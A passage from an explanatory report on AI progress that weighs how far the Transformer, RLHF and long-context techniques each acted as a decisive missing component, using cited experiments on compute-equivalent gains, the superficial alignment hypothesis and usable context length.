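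Ho's estimate is still 6.5 times as large. Earlier versions of the paper gave numbers closer to Ho's, and these are still in use. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a gain of 91 for 2017 and a total of 21,400 by 2025.

### Modest in 2017, decisive by 2023

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold per year for training compute. At that rate, a 7.9-fold gain equals about a year and a half of growth, a 77-fold gain about three years, and a 352-fold gain a little over four. All three are well short of a ten-year jump. But the same component equals nearly three times as many years of growth at the end of that range as at the start, and developers only had to keep buying more compute to get that increase, without improving the component itself.

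This can make one invention look like years of steady progress. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute, and the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025. Ho's method would count that as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, or nearly 40% a year, although the algorithm stayed the same. The choice of baseline has the same effect. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers with the same budget.

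A scale-dependent improvement also gets harder to overlook as compute grows. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, and somebody would notice. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument is a good reason to doubt that the field could have gone very long without the Transformer or something equally good.

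### How far to trust the 352

The LSTM experiments stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures come from extending a line across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, holding the fit fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, still account for most of the gain on a log scale. That conclusion is more robust than any of the individual numbers, but it assumes that both lines stay straight far beyond the data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, objects that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

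The LSTM in these experiments was also simple, with a single layer and a design that would have been available in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues tested a two-layer version, which did worse, but they left out later refinements. They acknowledge that researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, so better scaling methods might narrow the gap.

Other features of the comparison favour the LSTM. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues expect Transformers to show a larger advantage on longer texts. More importantly, the comparison counts operations but ignores how long they take. An LSTM that needs 77 times the compute and also leaves most of the chip idle would take far more than 77 times as long to train. The figure of 352 therefore excludes the speed gained from parallel training, which was the main reason for building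 the Transformer.

### Better data as a rival explanation

According to Epoch AI, better training data may explain most of the progress that people attribute to algorithms. GPT-2 came out almost six years before DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. If methods had improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs do not look that different. Meanwhile, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often AI-written text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Epoch AI also cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

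Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection from each of seven stages between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest data, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the oldest recipe.

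This is good evidence about the years after the Transformer but little evidence about the Transformer itself, because the oldest recipe tested was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. It fits well with Gundlach's finding that later changes to the design helped little. Data filtering may also matter less for big models. Patel and Han suggest that small models have so little capacity that carelessly chosen data hurts them a lot, while large ones can absorb almost anything useful.

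Data quality is a weaker explanation for the 22,000-fold estimate than for benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted Wikipedia and newspaper text, and Byrnes doubts that better data helps much with that kind of prediction. Their formula counts better data as better use of data, so Ho and colleagues could not separate the two. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they note that most of the older web collections lie within a factor of three of one another. Data could therefore explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap, but it could hardly account for a factor of 352, if that factor is right.

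### Could something else have done the job?

Researchers have since found ways to train recurrent networks in parallel. The newer designs include modernised LSTMs, state-space models such as Mamba, and linear attention, which keeps a running summary instead of comparing every word with every other. All of them use a fixed-size memory, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text is.

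Some of them are at least as good as Transformers when judged by loss alone. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained 292 Transformers and 380 models of a modernised LSTM called xLSTM, with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute, across budgets spanning almost five orders of magnitude. Its recurrent step needs fewer operations than attention, so the same compute can train a larger model. The group had developed xLSTM itself, but its comparison is far larger than Gundlach's and needs no extrapolation. The result suggests that much of the 352-fold gain reflects how poor the old LSTMs were, and that a better recurrent network could have achieved a good part of it.

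Loss can hide a weakness, though. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on a trillion tokens. The linear models matched or beat the Transformers on 13 standard benchmarks. He then gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, spread them through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for the first person's year. Every model was almost perfect when there was no text between the sentences. With 2,000 tokens of it, the 8-billion-parameter Transformers were right more than 97% of the time, and the best linear model of that size was right 68% of the time. With 4,000 tokens, about six pages, the best Transformer scored 94.6% and the best linear model 50.2%.

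Bahdanau and colleagues found much the same weakness in 2014. The memory is easily big enough for five names and years, so Allen-Zhu thinks the difficulty lies in learning. Because the question comes last, a recurrent model must learn to keep facts before there is any sign that they will matter, while a Transformer keeps every token and can look back. Allen-Zhu does not rule out that much longer training or better data would fix this.

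His experiments also show how easily researchers can credit the wrong component when they compare designs. One linear design, Gated DeltaNet, has an elaborate rule for correcting what is already in memory, and it beat a simpler design at every size. When Allen-Zhu gave both designs direct links to the three preceding tokens, which added less than 0.2% to the parameters, the lead almost disappeared. The elaborate rule had apparently helped mostly by making nearby tokens easier to reach.

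Developers of large models have settled on hybrids, which use full attention in only some layers. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model of the same name with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to SGLang's technical guide to running the model, also titled *Kimi K3*, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and 24 use full attention. *Kimi Linear*, an earlier report by the company's researchers, found that such a hybrid outperformed full attention in matched comparisons on both short and long texts. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss as other models that keep full attention in only a minority of layers. The attention-free models it lists, such as Mamba and RWKV, all have fewer than 15 billion parameters.

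There is a theoretical reason to keep a few full-attention layers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that extra linear layers add little, even if their number grows exponentially relative to the number of full ones. The proof concerns what a network can represent, not what it learns in practice, but it supports the same conclusion as the birth-year test.

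Language models probably needed some way to look back at exact words, and attention is still the only method that large models rely on for this. But they needed it in far fewer layers than the Transformer had. The rest of the Transformer's advantage came from a design that trains in parallel and keeps improving with compute. Modern recurrent networks offer that too, but they appeared years after 2017, and their success doesn't show that anyone would have found them sooner without the Transformer.

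## Did learning from human feedback add abilities or release them?

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions, but it often did not do what the user asked. It had learned to continue text, and on a web page the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments. When asked the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options, though it answered the question in about half of its attempts.

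Users could improve their chances of a good answer with a few-shot prompt, which gives the model some solved examples and leaves it to continue the pattern. Writing one took some skill. The improvement suggested that GPT-3 had more ability than it showed when people simply asked.

### Training on people's preferences

OpenAI's solution was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers had first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games and later used it to train models to summarise. Ouyang and colleagues used it to train GPT-3 to respond to a wide range of requests, with the help of about 40 contractors, and named the result InstructGPT.

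The contractors first wrote good answers to requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number as a score. Training minimises

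$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the contractor prefers $y_w$. If the reward model gives the winner 2 and the loser 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores them the wrong way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices about as well, at 72%.

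In the last step, the model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A model that pursues the score alone will drift toward answers that the reward model overrates. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model trained on demonstrations, and maximised the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}$$

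Here π is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as before loses 2.3β from its score.

This training made the model worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the decline by mixing some pre-training text into the last step.

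### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a good few-shot prompt. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large.

The extra training took less than 2% as much compute as pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations a second). Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60.

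Some of the improvement went beyond politeness. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it did no better than GPT-3 on many standard language benchmarks.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a test that separates ability from obedience fairly well. The models had to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The smallest versions of both, with about 350 million parameters, succeeded less than 2% of the time. On this task, ability came with size, and training a small model on instructions did not make up for its size.

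### More users without much more ability

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained by much the same method as InstructGPT, and it quickly gained millions of users. This growth is poor evidence of a sudden gain in ability, because Ouyang and colleagues had described InstructGPT eight months earlier and OpenAI's business customers were already using similar models. But for most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list, whereas ChatGPT was free and anyone could use it by typing into a web page.

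Human feedback still mattered for this, because few members of the public would have written few-shot prompts. It also made models better at the work people wanted done. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering, which are common in benchmarks because they are easy to mark, made up about 18%. A model could therefore become far more useful while its benchmark scores hardly changed.

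### What a penalty for drifting allows

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish this from adding an ability by what the model could already produce in a realistic number of attempts. Training releases an ability if it makes such behaviour more frequent, and adds one if it lets the model produce behaviour that it could not produce in that many attempts before.

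They also show why RLHF should mostly release abilities. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward $R$ and penalty, the new probability of each answer is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the old probabilities and does not replace them. Suppose the old model responds to a question with a proper answer 1% of the time and with more questions 99% of the time. If the reward for the answer is higher by 3β, the answer's share rises from 1% to 17%. An advantage of 5β raises it to 60%, and one of 10β to more than 99%. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly although nothing new has entered the model.

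An answer that the old model gives once in a trillion attempts would need an advantage of about 28β just to become as likely as the usual reply. In practice, the model would never produce it during training, so the reward model would never score it. Li and Liu therefore expect much of instruction following, formatting and style to be elicitation.

But the formula describes an ideal result, and a weak penalty allows large changes. It also has little bearing on demonstrations, which can contain things the model would never have produced by itself. Experiments are needed to determine whether post-training has added anything.

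### A thousand examples, or a prompt

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people (the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis"). If so, the later training should need only a few examples. The team trained LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without reinforcement learning. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote 200 of the answers itself.

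On 300 test prompts, people judged the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. These results are impressive for 1,000 examples, but they do not isolate the effect of RLHF, because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pre-trained models.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) replaced tuning with a prompt. The prompt, called URIAL, puts a general instruction and three example answers before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. OpenAI's models then graded each model's answers from 1 to 5. An untuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while the developer's own tuned version averaged 4.44. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 4.74 with the prompt and 4.67 after RLHF.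 The weaker 7-billion-parameter version scored higher after RLHF, with 4.47 compared to 4.33 with the prompt.

Lin and colleagues also had a tuned Llama 2 write answers, and checked which token the untuned version would have chosen at each position. The two models chose the same token at 77.7% of positions, and at 92.2% the tuned model's choice was among the untuned model's top three. The tokens that differed most were words such as "However" and "Thank", and the openings of refusals.

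This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are. At every position the untuned model is given the tuned model's answer so far, so it never has to continue from a bad start of its own. A few tokens can also matter a great deal. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) gave models a question about the price of some pastries, whose last step was to add $204, $160 and $330. The tuned model correctly wrote $694. An untuned model adjusted only to copy the tuned model's style set out the same steps but wrote $894.

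### Mathematics is a harder test than conversation

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the effect of Meta's own tuning these cheap methods recover on Llama 2:

| Version of Llama 2 | Maths, 7 billion parameters | Maths, 13 billion parameters | Harmfulness score, 7 billion (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.7% | 6.6% | 3.84 |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 5.8% | 11.4% | 4.63 |
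| Meta's tuned chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% | 1.00 |

In the smaller model, the URIAL prompt recovered 90% of the gain in safety but only 6% of the gain in school mathematics, so the hypothesis holds up well for safety but poorly for mathematics. In the larger model, the same prompt recovered 43% of the gain in mathematics, so a prompt that fails to release an ability in a small model may still release it in a larger one.

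Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found a serious problem with how LIMA and URIAL had measured success. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA copy's in 84% of cases and the mathematics copy's in fewer than 1%. GPT-4o can evidently rate a wrong answer above a correct one because it is chattier, so high ratings are weak evidence of a model's ability.

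Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to several thousand. They conclude that the hypothesis is an oversimplification. Lin and colleagues had conceded that models might still need tuning for mathematics, programming and agent tasks. But a rising score does not prove that the ability is new, since the training might be making an unreliable skill reliable.

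### How much information post-training supplies

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the dispute measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They looked for the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score on a task, counting any prompt, examples or extra parameters toward the program's length. If a very short program is enough, nearly everything the task requires must already be in the model.

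On school mathematics, the pre-trained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. That seems too little information to teach arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the model already.

But other results from the same experiments show that post-training both made existing ability much easier to reach and raised the best achievable score. The best score obtained from the pre-trained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, the model reached 82.8%. On a test of following instructions, the best score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%.

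The size of that second effect is uncertain. A cleverer search might have found better programs for the pre-trained model, and the developers had included training questions for both tests in their post-training data. Post-training in 2025 also involved much more than human feedback, including reinforcement learning on checked answers.

Late training is limited in what it can add. Allen-Zhu reports that a model pre-trained only on error-free mathematical solutions did not learn to correct its own errors in later training unless that training was about as long as pre-training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two simple operations on strings of digits, then used reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers, to get the models to combine them. Two of the models never improved because they never produced a correct combination that training could reward.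 The third, which had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems before reinforcement learning, went on to solve 48% of the test problems. When Qu first showed the other two models 100 worked combinations, reinforcement learning raised their test scores to 45% and 31%.

So the same training method can release an ability, add one or do nothing, depending on what the model can already do. GPT-3 was an unusually favourable case for releasing abilities with RLHF, because it already answered many requests properly some of the time.

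### Other improvements made after pre-training

Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT in a wider survey of improvements that developers can make without repeating pre-training. They sorted them into five types:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a web browser | over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
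| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries out code and searches among alternatives | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 attempts and submits the best | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

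Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The one-off cost was usually less than 1% of the cost of pre-training. Because many people can afford improvements this large after a model's release, the researchers recommend safety margins in tests for dangerous abilities.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and used only data from published papers. They usually looked for a smaller model with the improvement that beat a larger one without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. Researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their method look good, and some of the larger models were easy to beat because they had been trained on too little text for their size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with other models, the gain was smaller.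 The general finding that cheap changes can improve a model as much as a severalfold increase in training compute is more reliable than any single estimate in the table.

InstructGPT has one of the largest figures in the survey, a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions. Davidson and colleagues got it by multiplying a factor of 30 for the demonstrations by a factor of 130 for the reinforcement learning. They call the figure overly optimistic because it is based on human preference, which is what RLHF trains for. It is also high because size did little to make GPT-3 follow instructions, so matching InstructGPT by size alone would take an enormous model. On three other benchmarks the gain was above 130, and on many others there was none. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the added training took 0.31% as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI's own figures imply 1.8%, which is also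 small.

### A cheap component with many substitutes

Human feedback fits the idea of a missing component better than graphics processors or attention do, because everything else was already in place. Ouyang and colleagues used it to improve GPT-3, a finished model, without more pre-training or a new architecture. GPT-3 already had abilities that people could reach only with careful prompts.

The original GPT-3 can also be compared with InstructGPT to see how the model performs without training on human feedback. People preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompts for GPT-3, and the best one reduced that figure to 71%. If preferences follow the formula used to train the reward model, that prompt closed about half of the gap between the two models.

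A prompt, 1,000 examples or plain imitation of demonstrations can each produce much of RLHF's effect. GPT-3 therefore lacked some signal that it should answer the request, and RLHF was one good way to supply it. Some other kinds of instruction training worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks with instructions, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the two resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

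Whether the gain was a jump depends heavily on the measure. Contractors had not rated a series of earlier models on the same prompts, so the gain can't be compared directly with an earlier trend. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute that Gundlach and colleagues use, a 3,900-fold gain equals nearly six years of growth, and a 130-fold gain about three and a half. The 3,900 figure is a lower bound, but it comes from a measure that exaggerates the gain. On many benchmarks, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, so by those measures there was no jump.

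## What did long context make possible, and did it arrive suddenly?

A model's context window has to hold the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own answer. GPT-3's window in 2020 held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Leading models in late 2026 usually have a maximum of a million tokens, enough for ten copies of the first Harry Potter book by Epoch AI's count.

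### Two costs of a long text

One difficulty with long texts is the amount of computation they require. The number of comparisons in full attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 1,000 times as long needs a million times as many. Each layer also repeats these comparisons in dozens of parallel copies called heads.

The other cost is memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and recalculating the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes this as standard practice and notes that the store can become a bottleneck in larger models. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

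$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts one key and one value. That is about 0.33 MB per token, or some 330 GB for a million tokens. These are the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its parameters take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, so a million-token text would need more than twice as much memory as the model itself. Meta stopped at 128K tokens (131,072), which need about 43 GB.

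### The techniques that lengthened the window

The sum above would be eight times as large if each of the model's 64 query heads had its own keys and values. In 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed letting all the heads in a layer share one set, but this lowered quality. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) instead let small groups of heads share a set. With eight sets of keys and values, the model averaged 47.1 on seven language tests, compared with 47.2 for the original, and took 0.28 seconds per answer instead of 1.51. Converting a finished model took 5% of its original training compute.

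Standard software also wrote the whole table of comparison scores to the graphics processor's main memory, and that table grows with the square of the text's length. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) processes the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory. It keeps a running maximum and total, which are all softmax needs, and discards each block of scores. The result is exact. In a test on GPT-2, the arithmetic increased slightly, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Memory use grows in proportion to the text's length, though the number of comparisons still grows with its square.

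Models also failed on texts longer than those in their training. Many use rotary positions, a 2021 method that rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text, so that position affects an attention score only through the distance between two tokens. At distances not seen in training, scores can become enormous. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, June 2023) solved this by squeezing positions into the range used in training. To stretch a window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the method divides every position by four, so token 8,000 gets position 2,000 and token 5 gets position 1.25. With this method, 1,000 steps of further training extended the window of Meta's LLaMA models to 32,768 tokens. Without it, 10,000 steps had extended the window to only 2,560.

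Finally, a long text can be too big for one chip. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, published in October 2023, gave each chip one stretch of the text. The chips pass their keys and values around a ring while they calculate. The researchers measured the longest text on which 32 chips could train a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Longest text in tokens |
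|---|---|
| Standard attention | 4,000 |
| Attention in blocks, as in FlashAttention | 64,000 |
| The rest of each layer in blocks too | 128,000 |
| Ring Attention | 4,096,000 |

The table works as an ablation of memory limits, and no single row accounts for the whole gain. It measures only how much text fits in memory, and a model still has to learn to use long texts. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 800 billion tokens while lengthening its context window from 8K to 128K tokens in six stages, according to *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024).

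Squeezing the positions comes closest to a missing component, since it worked on already trained models within 1,000 steps of further training. It was also easy to find. Just before publishing, Chen, Wong and colleagues learned that the blogger kaiokendev had used the same trick to extend a model's context from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. But the trick would have achieved much less without FlashAttention, which Chen and Wong's team used in training. Long context fits Hughes's idea of reverse salients well, because solving one problem exposed the next.

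### Kalamang and code bases

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 (Pichai and Hassabis, *Our next-generation model*). Its context window held up to 1 million tokens, compared with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. In the best-known demonstration, the model used a grammar book in its prompt to translate English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. It did about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

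Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of the book mattered, using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their letters and words matched a reference translation:

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Score, English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 |
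| Grammatical explanations and other text without translations | 81,300 | 22.6 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 |
| A small selection of example sentences | 800 | 38.9 |

The explanations added almost nothing to the examples. In one translation direction, 800 words of examples beat the whole book, and in the other the whole book was one point ahead. The short prompt would probably have fit in a window of 4,096 tokens, so Kalamang is poor evidence that a long window was what models lacked. The long window mainly saved people the work of choosing the right sentences. The comparison with a human is also weak, because the human translator was not fluent and graded both their own translations and Gemini's.

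Code bases are a better example, because a change in one file can break something in another. In their announcement of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Pichai and Hassabis say the model can suggest changes and explain how the parts fit together when given more than 100,000 lines of code. That takes about a million tokens by Epoch AI's rule of thumb of ten tokens a line, whereas a 4,096-token window holds about 400 lines. But they report no measured result, and software can also search a code base and show the model only the relevant files.

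A longer window helps surprisingly little with ordinary text prediction. Chen, Wong and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Giving their smallest model 16 times as much text lowered its perplexity on books from 7.23 to 6.77, or about 6%. Predicting most words in a book evidently requires only the last few pages. Long context mainly helps with tasks that need information from much earlier in the text.

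### Stated and usable length

A model may fail to use text that fits in its context window. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models a question and ten documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 76.8% of the time when that document came first, but only 61.2% when it came fifth. The version with a 16K window scored about the same (76.9% and 61.0%).

By 2024, models had largely solved the simplest test, finding one planted sentence. Gemini 1.5 Pro did it 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. Epoch AI used two harder tests, one on understanding stories and the other on finding the right passage in a conversation that also contained a similar one. It estimated the length at which each model's accuracy would fall to 80%:

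| Model | Release | Stated window | Estimated length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 876,900 |

The model with the longest stated window in this table has the shortest usable length. Among the best models, usable length grew more than 250-fold in nine months, but the estimates are noisy. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released two weeks apart in spring 2025 had estimated usable lengths of 122,500 and 13,600 tokens. The figure for the June version is also partly extrapolated, because the story test stopped at 192,000 tokens. When the conversation contained seven similar passages instead of one, that version stayed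 above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

Tests from 2026 still show models doing much worse on longer inputs. *CorpusQA* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on questions about a large collection of documents fell from 80 at 128,000 tokens to 51 at a million. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median drop of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Much of the drop came from models inventing answers about things that were not in the documents.

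*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Raising the maximum length from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the average score by 24%, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7. Scores generally fell less on code than on finding passages, where Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 85 to 50. Some of these losses are due simply to window limits, because the testers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model.

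Longer texts can also make the task harder. Chroma, a company that sells search software for AI systems, varied only the length of the input, and performance was still uneven across 18 models. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on texts of around 128,000 tokens, but all of them did badly on harder questions at the same length.

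Models that reason at length before answering generally lost less of their score on long texts in Huang's tests, but this may be because they are newer and better in other ways. In the three models that Huang and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the score in both length ranges, but it reduced the percentage lost only in Kimi-K2.5. So reasoning seems to improve performance on texts of any length more than it reduces the drop on long ones.

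### A burst of growth, then a plateau

Whether stated context length jumped depends on which earlier trend is used for comparison. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists OpenAI's windows as 512 tokens in 2018, 1,024 in 2019, 2,048 in 2020 and 4,096 in 2022, which is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI found growth of about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025 (90% confidence interval 10 to 50). That estimate covers models whose windows were among the ten longest when they were released.

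Context windows grew from 4,096 tokens to a million in about two years, which would have taken more than ten years at the old rate. This growth came in several steps, none of them equal to ten years of progress at the old rate. GPT-4 reached 32,768 tokens in 2023, Claude 2 reached 100,000 in July of that year, and Claude 2.1 reached 200,000 in November. Gemini's step from there to a million would have taken about three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. The old rate is based on one company's models.

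The 30-fold growth has not continued. At that rate, a context window of a million tokens in June 2025 would have grown to more than 100 million by November 2026. That month, EconoTimes (2026) reported that a cloud provider listed a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. Cost is probably a large part of the reason. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run. Software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic's Claude 3 models could already take more than a million tokens in March 2024, although Anthropic initially offered 200,000. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google still charged extra for very long prompts.

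### When gradual growth switches on a new use

Some tasks are impossible until the whole input fits in the model's context. In the Path-X test, a model reads a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and decides whether a line connects two dots. That takes about 16,000 tokens, and no Transformer had beaten chance before FlashAttention. Dao and colleagues' model was right 61.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On a version with four times as many pixels, a variant that skips some of the comparisons between tokens reached 63.1%. So a small increase in length can make a new ability possible, though in this case the ability was weak at first.

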